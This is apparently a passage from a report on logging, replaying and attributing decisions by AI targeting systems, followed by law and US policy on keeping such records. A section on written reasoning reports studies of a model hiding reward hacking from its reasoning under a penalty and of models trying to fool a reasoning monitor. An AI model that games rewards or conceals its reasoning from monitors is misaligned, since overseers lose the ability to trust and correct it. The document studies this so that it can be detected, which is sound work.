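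Some designs for small chips also halt the processor until a remote checker replies to a log of the path the software took through its code. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) describes a prototype that splits the log memory in two, so that the chip can fill one half while it sends the other. The prototype halts the processor only when both halves are full and no reply has come.

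This design can handle a slow link but not a lost one, because a jammed device would fill both halves and then stop. Halting makes sense when the goal is to prevent an attacker who controls the software from destroying the evidence. A weapon would have to move the full half to local storage and keep operating.

A force can get most of the benefit of a remote copy without waiting for it. While the link works, the recorder can send every record as soon as it is ready, which takes 160 kilobits a second in the example. An hour without a link leaves a backlog of 72 megabytes, which a link of 1 megabit a second would clear in about 11 minutes while also carrying new records.

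### What local logging costs

Several recent tests give figures for these local steps. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) timed signed records of decisions on 2,048-byte requests, which are about the size of a record in the example. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured a recorder that links each event to the previous one. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on password protection, timed a basic cryptographic operation on very small chips. The documentation for PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, reports how long memory cards take to write data.

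| Step | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Record and link one event (*AuditWeave*) | 0.02 ms | One server core |
| Append a line to a file and force it to storage (Shaw) | 0.09 ms | Laptop |
| Sign a record and pass it to the operating system (Beshane) | 0.14 ms | Apple M4 Pro |
| Compute a keyed code for a short message (*ARMOR*) | 0.13 to 0.34 ms | Small, cheap chips |
| Sign a record and force it to storage (Beshane) | About 4 ms with one worker, 16 ms with four | Apple M4 Pro |
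| Store a record in a linked database log (Shaw) | About 13 ms | Laptop |
| Longest write of a 4-kilobyte block (PX4) | 8 to 500 ms, depending on the card | Drone flight controllers |

On most of this hardware, the hypothetical computer could wait for its storage every time, because even 16 milliseconds is less than a sixth of its cycle. Beshane's times rise with the number of workers because the workers queue to write to a single log, so a program that makes one decision at a time would not have that problem.

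Slow memory cards are the main reason to log asynchronously. According to PX4, most of the cards its developers tested pause several times a minute, for several hundred milliseconds at a time. A decision program that waited through a 500-millisecond pause would miss five cycles, but one that wrote to a buffer would miss none and would need only 10 kilobytes of memory to hold the five records that arrived during the pause. PX4 logs about 50 kilobytes a second by default, more than twice the rate in this example, and loses data if a pause lasts long enough to fill the buffer.

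Small chips also need longer for a full record than for the short message in the table. If the method is SHA-256, a common standard, a 2-kilobyte record takes about nine times as long, or roughly 1 to 3 milliseconds, which still fits easily.

None of these figures comes from a weapon's own computer. The flight controllers in PX4's table are the closest, since they run real-time software on small drones. The laptop and server results are useful mainly for comparing designs.

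Under heavy load, the design of the recorder matters more than the cryptography. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a recorder that logs what programs ask a server's operating system to do, and compares it with three other recorders in seven stress tests.

| Recorder | Tamper-evident | Entries lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier design | Yes | 31 to 98 per cent |
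| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 10 to 52 per cent |
| eAudit | No | 0 to 4.9 per cent |
| Nitro | Yes | 0 to 2.2 per cent |

Adding cryptography to a fast recorder made it perform much worse, but Nitro lost no more entries than the unprotected version in any test. Nitro has each processor core sign its own entries and moves entries to storage in larger, less frequent batches. The test servers were far busier than a computer making ten decisions a second, so the percentages from these tests do not carry over to weapons.

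A careless design could still be too slow at ten decisions a second. *Traceable World State* (2026) describes a robot log that checks every earlier record before adding a new one. If each check took 0.02 milliseconds, the time *AuditWeave* needed to record an event, the checking would fill the 100-millisecond cycle after a little over eight minutes. It is better to check old records only when the system restarts. Beshane's program does this, and it took about one second to check and sort 100,000 records.

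### Making later changes detectable

A tamper-evident log lets a reviewer detect later changes and deletions. Most designs use a hash function, which turns any data into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data that gives the same one. In a hash chain, the recorder computes a code for each record from the record itself and the code before it:

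`h_i = H(h_(i-1), m_i)`

Here `m_i` is record number i, `h_i` is its code and `H` is the hash function. If someone changes a score in record 500 from 0.87 to 0.57, the record no longer matches its code. If they replace that code too, record 501 no longer matches its code, and so on to the end of the log. A SHA-256 code is 32 bytes, so it makes a 2-kilobyte record 1.6 per cent larger.

The formula contains no secret, so a forger who controls the whole log can recompute every code after record 500. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, therefore signs the latest code at intervals or deposits it with a separate trusted service. A deposited code protects every record up to that point because it depends on all of them. A drone could send one in about a quarter of a second over a weak 1-kilobit-per-second link. A forger can still rewrite any records added since the last deposit.

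A drone with no link can't deposit codes, but it can use keys that change. The drone and its headquarters start with the same secret key. For each record, the drone computes a tag, which only someone with the current key can produce, and then replaces the key:

`t_i = MAC(k_i, h_i)`

`k_(i+1) = H(k_i)`

`MAC` stands for message authentication code, the function that produces the tag `t_i` from the key `k_i`. After computing the new key, the drone erases the old one. If the enemy captures the drone after record 5,000, its memory holds only the key for record 5,001. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the captor cannot recover the key for record 500 and forge its tag, but can still add false records from 5,001 onwards. Headquarters can compute every key from the first one and check the whole log.

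*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) credits this approach to Schneier and Kelsey (1999) and notes that it needs careful key management. A force that loses the first key can no longer check the log.

The captor could also delete the last hundred records, leaving a shorter log in which every tag is correct. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by keeping one running tag for the whole log in memory and encrypting the copies that Nitro stores along the way. To shorten the log, the captor would need an earlier value of the running tag but could not decrypt the stored copies.

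This works less well for weapons, because the running tag disappears when the power fails. After a crash, investigators could check the log up to the last stored tag, but they could not tell whether someone had deleted later records or the crash had destroyed them.

Keys that change over time protect the log from the enemy but not from its owner, because headquarters holds the first key and could forge every record. If the owner's conduct might later be questioned, an outside body needs to receive codes from the log as the records are made. An army could agree to this without revealing its operations, since nobody can reconstruct a detailed record from a 32-byte code.

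### What an intact log does not prove

A log can pass every check and still be incomplete. Shaw demonstrated this by deliberately weakening a setting so that the database reported decisions as stored before they reached the disk. Shaw then crashed the database in each of five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, for a total of seven. Every hash chain still passed, because the missing records were the newest and the remaining ones still matched.

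Shaw found the losses only by comparing the log with notes that the clients had kept separately. Investigators could check an air-defence battery's log in a similar way, by comparing the launches it records with the number of missiles missing from the launchers.

They also can't assume that every event reached the recorder. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the records it receives. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can show that a record is unaltered without showing which legally important fact the record establishes. Tamper evidence also doesn't make a record true. A hash chain would have protected the Patriot computer's misleading "probable kill" signals in 1991 just as well as accurate ones.

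A recorded decision may not have led to action. In Shaw's tests of 13 kinds of failure, the log included 287 decisions that never reached a client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's software would have timed out. A weapon's log therefore needs separate entries for the decision to fire, the launcher's receipt of the command and the launch.

### Keeping a failed recorder from stopping the weapon

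Beshane's program stops if it cannot write a record. When Shaw filled the storage in a test, the program refused every request until there was space again. Stopping is reasonable for a bank, which can repeat a refused payment. An air-defence battery may have less than half a minute to stop a missile, so it has to keep working when its recorder fails.

When this happens, a system can still record that evidence is missing. Shaw's program has a second mode that lets an action go ahead without a recorded decision, and the client saves a "gap marker" to note this. Shaw crashed the database, the decision program and a supporting memory store in separate runs. All 5,647 actions in this mode left a decision record, a gap marker or both. An investigator could use gap markers to tell a recorder failure from a period in which nothing happened.

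A weapon's decision program should never wait for space in the log buffer. If the buffer is full, the program should discard the record, add one to a count of discarded records and continue. Running the recorder on its own processor, with its own power supply, prevents most of its faults from spreading.

A one-way link between the two computers goes further by preventing the recorder from sending anything back. This might also have reassured the commanders at Dhahran. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) recommends a one-way link for high-impact automated cyber defence, mainly so that the AI cannot rewrite the evidence, but it reports no measurements.

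A recorder can take capacity from the system it records, even if it never fails. Many robots use ROS 2, a software framework in which programs subscribe to one another's messages. A standard recorder subscribes too, so the sender has to transmit an extra copy of each message. If a camera sends ten 200-kilobyte images a second, the recorder adds 2 megabytes a second of network traffic.

Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ros2probe*, found that such tools made the intended recipient lose 38.5 per cent of its messages on a full network. Their own tool copies data already passing through the network and caused no losses. They tested it on a laptop, a Raspberry Pi and an Nvidia Jetson, from the same family of computers as the modules in the wreckage of the Molniya attack drone.

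Passive copying depends on unencrypted messages, which a military network may not allow. It also captures only what programs send to one another, so the recorder can't store the options the decision program rejected unless the programmers include them in a message.

### Memory that survives the crash

Aircraft flight recorders are the best evidence that a record can survive violent destruction. They are separate units that run throughout the flight and keep their memory in an armoured, insulated case. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, its recorders lay about 3,900 metres down for nearly two years, and investigators could still read the data. The recorder on the Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003 also survived.

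Flight recorders also have an institutional advantage. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that the manufacturer seals the recorder and an independent investigator opens it, so the evidence does not depend on the crew's word.

A strong case does not help if the recorder has no power. When a Jeju Air jet crashed in South Korea in December 2024, both of its recorders had stopped about four minutes earlier. A weapon's recorder needs a small battery or capacitor to save the data still in its buffer, which is at most 20 kilobytes in the example. The slowest card in PX4's table writes 196 kilobytes a second and can pause for half a second, so one second of reserve power should normally be enough.

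The recorder must also keep its files readable if it stops suddenly. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes an experiment that ran a learned model on a spacecraft, recorded the data on board and sent it to Earth later. In ground tests, the recorder took about ten minutes to finish and close a compressed 5-gigabyte file. Some data could also be left unfinished and hard to recover. The team therefore recorded without compression and compressed the files before transmission.

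A crashing drone has little time to save its log. *AgiPIX* (2026), a design for inspection drones, uses a logger that splits recordings into segments and limits their length and memory use. If the last segment is damaged, investigators should still be able to read the earlier ones.

Armoured memory is practical for ships, missile batteries, crewed aircraft and large reusable drones, but it may cost more than a small attack drone. A missile battery can also, more cheaply, send a second copy of its log by cable to a vehicle a few hundred metres away, where a missile that hits the battery is unlikely to destroy the copy.

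### Clocks that disagree

Investigators often have to combine logs from several machines. An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose about 72 milliseconds an hour (20 parts in a million). If one machine's clock runs fast and another's runs slow by that amount, the clocks will differ by 1.4 seconds after ten hours, which is 14 decision cycles in the example. The combined log could then show a missile leaving the launcher before the operator approved the shot. Machines normally correct their clocks by satellite navigation or over a network, but an enemy may be jamming both.

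Investigators can put most events in order without accurate clocks if each decision has a unique number and every machine that handles the decision records that number. Shaw matched clients' notes to the log by number, without using the time. The system must never reuse a number, unlike the computer on the Vincennes, which reused track number 4474.

Each machine should also record the sender's time beside its own whenever a message arrives. If a message sent by cable at 14:02:10.0 on the sender's clock arrives at 14:02:11.4 on the receiver's, the receiver's clock is about 1.4 seconds ahead of the sender's, and investigators can correct for the difference. When a machine resets its clock, it should log the size of the change and leave earlier recorded times unchanged.

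### What to delete first

Video recorded at 5 megabits a second takes up 2.25 gigabytes an hour, about 31 times as much as the decision records in the example. A recorder that is short of space should therefore delete routine video and engineering data first. It should keep the decision records, the operators' actions and at least one picture of every target for as long as possible. Before it deletes a file, it should log the file's name, time and hash. Investigators would then know what is missing and could check any copy that turns up elsewhere.

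Removing repeated entries also saves space. Zhao and colleagues built a version of Nitro that cut redundant entries by 88 per cent in stress tests and 50 per cent in more ordinary use, but they still recommend the full version for government facilities and critical infrastructure. In a weapon's log, even ten nearly identical recommendations a second not to fire show how a score changed and how long the crew had to notice. A recorder could drop some entries from quiet periods and keep every entry from the minutes before a launch.

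Simple deletion rules can unexpectedly erase evidence in war. PX4 stores logs in dated folders when it has the time and in numbered folders when it does not. When it clears old logs, it starts with the kind of folder it is not currently using. A drone that starts up under satellite jamming may not have the time, so it would delete its dated logs first, including any from an attack that investigators want to examine. To prevent this, the software could lock the log of any flight that used a weapon until someone confirms that a copy exists elsewhere.

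## Reconstructing why a learned model gave its output

An intact log can show that an image model gave a lorry a score of 0.71 and recommended it as a target, but not why the model gave that score. An engineer can find the line in a hand-written rule that produced a result, but a learned model computes its score from millions of numbers adjusted during training, and usually no single number represents "missile launcher". Investigators can still learn a lot by running the model again, first on the original inputs and then on altered ones.

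### A score just above the threshold

Suppose the model recommends any object that scores at least 0.70. It scores the lorry 0.71, an officer approves the strike, and the lorry turns out to have been carrying irrigation pipes. By the time an investigator arrives, the developers have updated the model. The new version scores the same video frame 0.68 and recommends nothing.

The investigator might misread this result as a sign that somebody altered the log. The ministry might announce that the update has fixed the fault, although a drop of 0.03 on one picture is very weak evidence of that, and the new version may score other lorries with pipes even higher. To reproduce the recommendation, an investigator needs the original version, which will give 0.71 again and confirm the log entry.

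The force also needs to keep a record of the threshold. If the developers lowered it to 0.65 in the same update, the new version would still recommend the lorry at 0.68, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. The log should also hold the unrounded score, because a screen that shows two decimal places displays both 0.696 and 0.704 as 0.70, though only 0.704 meets the threshold.

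Old versions of an image model need little storage, because the force saves each version once rather than once per decision. A 500-megabyte model that developers update every week would add 26 gigabytes a year to the archive.

### What a replay needs

An investigator can replay a decision faithfully only with an accurate copy of everything that affected the output. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) lists what operators of civilian AI agents would have to record. The table adapts the main items to targeting.

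| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The input exactly as the model received it | The archive holds a compressed or cropped copy that scores differently |
| Outside data, such as a target database entry, and when the system read it | The replay reads a corrected entry and the error disappears |
| Model version, settings and thresholds | A newer version gives a different answer |
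| The source of any random choices | The replay takes a different path |
| Surrounding software and type of processor | Small differences in arithmetic change a borderline score |

Reconstructing a run takes particular care when the system makes random choices. A language model, for example, often picks each word partly at random. The computer makes these choices using a sequence of numbers that depends on a starting value, called the seed. To restart the system partway through a run, an investigator needs the seed and the position the system had reached in the sequence.

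Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, showed that replays can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. They saved 24 states partway through simulated tasks in which software tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script then continued each task from five copies of the saved state, which had identical hashes. The five copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved copies had left out the position in the random sequence. Once the researchers restored it, all 24 matched the original run.

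Several identical replays therefore prove little unless they also match the original record. In this experiment, the final result of every task stayed the same, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. An investigator should compare the intermediate scores as well as the final recommendation.

A different processor can also change the answer slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Parallel chips split long sums into parts, and another chip or software library may split them differently. The effect on an image score is usually tiny. It would be unlikely to push a score of 0.71 below the threshold, but it could push 0.7000001 below it.

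Language models on shared servers vary much more. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with demand, and that batch size affects the output. According to Mahale, the company sent one prompt 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and then diverged. When it used calculation routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells AI for editing code, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 per cent, which would lengthen a ten-second analysis to more than 13 seconds.

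If a command uses a language model on a busy shared server, its investigators may never be able to reproduce an output exactly. They can instead run the original version of the model 100 times on the same inputs and report how often the recommendation reappears. A recommendation that reappears 97 times probably follows from the inputs, while one that reappears 12 times was partly due to chance.

Disconnected operation makes replay easier because a drone that runs its own model on one picture at a time doesn't share a server. Shah (2026) observed in *Causal Agent Replay* that a local model handling a single stream of requests with a fixed seed replays exactly. Mahale warns that even a well-controlled replay may fail on another type of chip or software version, so a force should keep a few of the original onboard computers. The inputs also have to survive, which is much harder to ensure with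 an attack drone.

### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual test changes one input or component and runs the system again to see whether the result changes. If a model mistook a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, an investigator could edit the pipes out of the picture. If the launcher score then fell from 0.71 to 0.35, the pipes probably caused the mistake. The investigator could then try the model on other lorries carrying pipes to see whether the mistake was common.

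HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe a similar case in a submarine surveillance scenario, where an image model cannot classify a boat as military or civilian. A heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the score, suggests that a fishing boat's harpoon wrongly raised the "military" score. Replacing the harpoon with plain deck in the image would test this.

The edited picture has to look natural. If a black rectangle covers the harpoon, the image is unlike any in the model's training data, so the score may change because of the rectangle rather than the missing harpoon. It is safer to try several realistic replacements. Mahale rejects deleting whole steps from an AI agent's run for the same reason, and prefers to have the agent redo the choice.

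An investigator can also test components in this way. In a chain of programs, they can give the ranking program the correct label, "lorry", and see whether it still ranks the object first. If it does, the image model's mistake was not the only problem.

### Dividing blame among several models and people

Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that pays a refund it should have refused. The step that issues the payment only carries out a decision made one step earlier. Shah's software keeps everything before a chosen step fixed, has the model redo that step, and runs the rest of the task many times. It then measures how often the bad outcome recurs.

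Reading the log is a poor substitute. Shah reports that language models asked to find the decisive step in a transcript were right only about 14 per cent of the time on a standard test. Statistics from many logs can also mislead. In a collection of attacks on AI agents examined by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, replies from outside services carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but 84.6 per cent of the tasks used that route, so the first figure does not show that agents handle such replies especially badly. Likewise, if Maven had contributed to 85 per cent of all strikes and 85 per cent of mistaken ones, the second figure would be no evidence against it.

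Rerunning the steps can also mislead, as Mahale showed on a simulated chain of four steps. One step retrieves a piece of information, the last step follows that information nine times in ten, and the other two have no effect on the result. Rerunning the chain from the first step, one of those two, changed the result, on average, exactly as much as rerunning it from the retrieval, because the retrieval ran again too. Reusing the original random numbers removed this false effect, but the retrieval then appeared to do nothing in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out.

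Shah deals with the false effect by blaming the last step at which a fresh choice could still have changed the outcome. On Mahale's chain, this rule picked the final step in all 60 runs, while Mahale's measure picked the retrieval step in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable and Mahale's measure finds which step's choice made the difference. At Minab, Shah's rule would probably point to the final approval or the launch, while Mahale's measure might point to the outdated database entry. An inquiry therefore has to specify which of the two it is looking for.

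An outcome may also depend on two failures together. Suppose a strike happens only if the image model mislabels a lorry and the officer misses the error. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the strike, so testing one mistake at a time assigns full blame to each, or 200 per cent in total. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging how much each factor adds across every possible combination of the others.

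Shah checked the method on a simulated failure that occurred only if two steps both went wrong; a third step was irrelevant. The figures imply that each of the two steps would go wrong with probability 0.3 if rerun, so both would go wrong by chance with probability 0.09. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.91 to split equally between the two steps, or 0.455 each. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for the third step.

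*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a simpler yes-or-no definition. A step is responsible for a failure if at least one of several suggested replacements would have led to success. A language model writes the suggestions, so the method can miss a step that caused the failure if the model does not suggest the right correction.

This work is not yet ready for use in a military inquiry. Shah used simulated chains and imitation tools. Mahale published a plan for testing whether ordinary monitoring tools identify the true cause of a decision, but had no live system to run it on. Nobody can rerun a missile launch, so investigators would need a simulator for that part of the chain.

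Investigators cannot rerun a person's decision either, because an officer who approved a disastrous strike can't look at the same screen again without knowing what happened. They could show the screen to other officers who do not know the case. If 14 out of 20 also approved the strike, the display or the procedure probably contributed. But with so few officers, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent, and the test would not reproduce the pressure the original officer faced.

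A numerical share of the cause also does not measure guilt. A calculation that assigns 0.45 to the officer and 0.45 to the model leaves out whether the officer had 20 seconds or an hour to decide, and who set that limit.

### Measuring how much of a decision is traceable

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* proposes three measures for scoring the record. Evidence traceability is the share of the factors in a decision that can be traced back to a sensor reading. Temporal continuity is the share of a period that the record covers, so a minute of operation with gaps totalling three seconds scores 95 per cent. Decision reconstructability is the share of decisions for which the record contains the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice.

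The paper tested these measures on 500 decisions by a simulated warehouse robot. It faced situations such as a worker crossing its path or a forklift on a collision course, and the simulation added faults such as missing camera data and cut-off explanations. When a worker came within 1.5 metres, for example, the robot stopped and logged that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. An investigator could check such an entry by replaying the decision with the worker further away.

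The robot scored 98.6 per cent for evidence traceability, 99.0 for temporal continuity and 98.1 for reconstructability. Keeping the record took 0.12 milliseconds per decision, a negligible part of the robot's 100-millisecond cycle. However, the scores depend heavily on how many faults the simulation added. The reconstructability score also conflicts with the paper's own count of 23 records out of 500 that could not be fully reconstructed, which would make the score 95.4 per cent. The paper's scores for rival explanation methods are estimates made without running them, so its claim to outperform them is weak.

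A system could score highly on these measures and still have serious problems. A three-second gap rarely matters on a quiet night unless it includes a launch, when it matters a great deal. A decision also counts as reconstructable if the log contains any reason, even a false one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, lists shared record formats and realistic tests among the open problems. According to Mahale, the survey found no agreed definitions for measures of this kind. An army that writes "98 per cent traceability" into a contract should therefore also define the measure and require complete records for every use of a weapon.

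### Stored scores, later explanations and written reasoning

If nobody has altered the log, a stored score is reliable evidence of what number the software produced at the time, but not of why it produced that number. The scores of the rejected candidates help a little, because they show whether the choice was close.

An explanation generated afterwards may give the wrong reason for an output. The Space Review's essay objects to explanations from a second model. That objection applies less to methods that examine the original model, but their results depend on the analyst's choices. Mahale cites a companion study of explanations that identify which internal parts of a model produced an output. When two analyses differed only in defensible choices of method, they reached different conclusions in 73.2 per cent of pairs. Two honest experts could therefore give a court conflicting accounts of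 the same model.

Many military systems combine neural networks with written rules. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB point out that such a system needs an explanation of each part and of how the parts work together, which they call highly challenging.

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text has an advantage over a later explanation because it is written before anyone knows that a strike has gone wrong. It also reads like the reasons an officer might give, but it can leave out what influenced the answer.

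Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit how it produced its output. The evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. In a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during training, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

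Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Even before the penalty had much effect, the model failed to mention about one hack in nine.

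An army could make the same mistake with good intentions. If developers penalised a targeting assistant whenever its reasoning mentioned relying on old imagery, it might learn to keep relying on the imagery without mentioning it. Its reasoning would then look better to an auditor but be less useful. Developers should penalise the bad recommendation without penalising the reasoning that accompanies it.

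Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. METR (2025), a group that tests AI models, describes a Google DeepMind experiment that asked models to solve a hard science problem while making their reasoning look like it was about another subject. Neither of the two Gemini models tested fooled a monitoring model without help. By this logic, the reasoning behind a long comparison of intelligence reports should reveal more than a sentence justifying a quick label.

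That advantage may shrink as models do more of their work without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which operates outside the usual sequential reasoning.

Investigators can test a written reason the way they test any other suspected cause. If the model wrote that a lorry was suspicious because it stood beside a radar, they can remove the radar from the input and run the model 100 times. If the model still recommends the lorry in 95 runs, the radar was probably not decisive.

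### Simpler models and explicit rules

An army could avoid some of these difficulties by using written rules or models simple enough to read. In the Patriot cases, GAO traced the clock error at Dhahran from the code and the running time, and the RAF Board could identify the criteria that matched a descending Tornado. Readable rules made the faults easier to find afterwards but did not prevent the deaths.

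The usual objection to readable models is that they perform worse. Developers train models to recognise a lorry under trees because nobody has written a satisfactory set of rules for doing it from raw pixels. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* argues that readable controllers typically perform worse than the neural networks they replace, but it doesn't give a figure for the loss. Buyers need that figure for their own task. If a neural network labels 95 per cent of objects correctly and a readable model 92 per cent, the readable model makes 30 more mistakes per 1,000 objects, so it is worth using only if it helps people catch more than 30 mistakes per 1,000.

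A mixed design gives up less. The learned model labels the object, and written rules decide whether the system may recommend it. The Space Review cites a published system that produces permissible options using deontic logic, a formal way of expressing what is permitted, forbidden or required. A targeting system could apply rules such as "do not recommend a building if the latest imagery is more than 90 days old". The log would record which rule blocked or allowed each target. Checking a date and a score takes a computer far less than a millisecond. Such a rule would have stopped the Minab recommendation if the database held the correct date of the imagery.

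These rules still depend on the learned model's labels. If the model labels a bus as a launcher, a rule that permits attacks on launchers will permit an attack on the bus. The mixed design makes the permission easy to audit but leaves the label as hard to explain as before.

### When replay is enough

In many inquiries, investigators do not need to know why a model produced a score. They can replay the event with the original version to establish whether the log is accurate, whether the software behaved as built, and whether an update changed the result. Judging an officer who approved a strike depends mainly on what the screen showed and what the officer knew, so explaining the model's internal workings would add little.

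A commander also doesn't need a full explanation to decide whether to withdraw a model. If the original version labels 40 out of 200 pipe-carrying lorries as launchers, the commander has enough reason to stop using it near farms. Developers need to know more, because a repair that only lowers the score for pipes might leave the model confusing launchers with drilling rigs or timber lorries.

Counterfactual tests can help when replay is not enough to settle which of several causes mattered, or how the model will behave in untried conditions. Like replay, they need the original model version and inputs. A force that stores only a written explanation has no way to test it later. If it also keeps the version and inputs, it can run better tests years later as methods improve.

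## Who must keep records and who may read them

An investigator can replay a decision only if somebody kept the software and the inputs and is willing to hand them over. Engineers can make them easy to keep and share, but laws, policies and contracts determine whether anyone does so. Most of the rules armed forces now follow endorse auditable AI but don't require a record of any particular attack.

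### What the law of armed conflict implies

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. A Patriot crew with one minute to react is therefore required to do less to verify a target than a planning staff with several days.

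To apply this test, an investigator needs to know what the commander knew, how much time the commander had, and which checks were available. A good decision record contains all three. It can also clear a commander who acted reasonably on information that turned out to be wrong. But the protocol does not specify how armies should preserve these facts.

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for and prosecute people suspected of grave breaches, such as wilful killing. The ICRC reads customary law as requiring states to investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed. An army can't investigate properly if it has let the evidence disappear, so the duty strongly implies that it must preserve records once anyone suspects a crime.

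The case for a duty to create logs in advance is weaker, because a government could argue that military investigators can still rely on witnesses, orders and wreckage, as they did before weapons had computers. That argument fails for an autonomous weapon that selected its own target, because no witness can describe how it did so.

Many mistaken strikes also don't meet the threshold for a war-crimes investigation, since an honest and reasonable mistake is not a war crime. The death of the student at al-Qaim might never have led to such an investigation. Only a policy that applies to all civilian harm would cover cases like his.

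No treaty in force expressly requires a log of what an AI system did in an attack. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has documentation duties but excludes national defence. The nearest military precedents are two protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). One requires armies to record where they lay mines, and the other requires them, as far as practicable, to "record and retain information on the use of explosive ordnance". These records are meant to help clear the ground afterwards, so they cover the type, number and location of munitions but not the reasons for an attack. Still, by agreeing to these protocols, governments have accepted that soldiers can keep records in combat.

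### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Under the same convention, governments told an expert group on autonomous weapons to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Before the group's March session, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* noted that some participants wanted to restore previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability that was missing from the draft. The group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

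A review conference in November then had to decide what to do with that work. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the same outcome as more talks without a firm commitment.

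The talks impose no record-keeping duty now and are unlikely to produce one before late 2028. Because the convention works by consensus, any single government can block a logging clause. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so even a strong clause might not apply to decision-support systems such as Maven or Lavender. Drafters who want a modest clause could adapt the wording on explosive ordnance, which some major military powers have already accepted.

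### What "auditable" means in American policy

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to choose technology and data that are "auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published an annotated copy in which Paul Scharre pointed out that this clause was new. He linked it to deep learning, which often produces systems that are hard to explain.

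The clause binds the whole department, but it covers the technology and its data sources, not individual engagements. It also does not define "relevant personnel". A programme office could therefore comply by giving its own engineers access to the training data and design documents, even if the weapon kept no record of what it fired at. The directive sets no retention period.

It does contain a partial logging rule. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the department must collect system data as directed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office also sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service. The director could therefore require a full decision record for every engagement. The office may lack the staff to enforce that requirement, because in May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

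Senior officials must also review and approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need this review, and that exemption could cover the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Systems that skip the review must still use auditable technology, but they miss a check by somebody outside the programme. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in an online library of AI laws and policies, reproduces statutory language requiring notification of such waivers.

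The directive leaves a larger gap for decision-support software, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It does cover functions within a weapon that alert operators to possible targets or prioritize selected targets, so a lawyer could argue that software wired directly to a launcher is part of the weapon. Maven probably falls outside the directive because it sends its output to people and headquarters.

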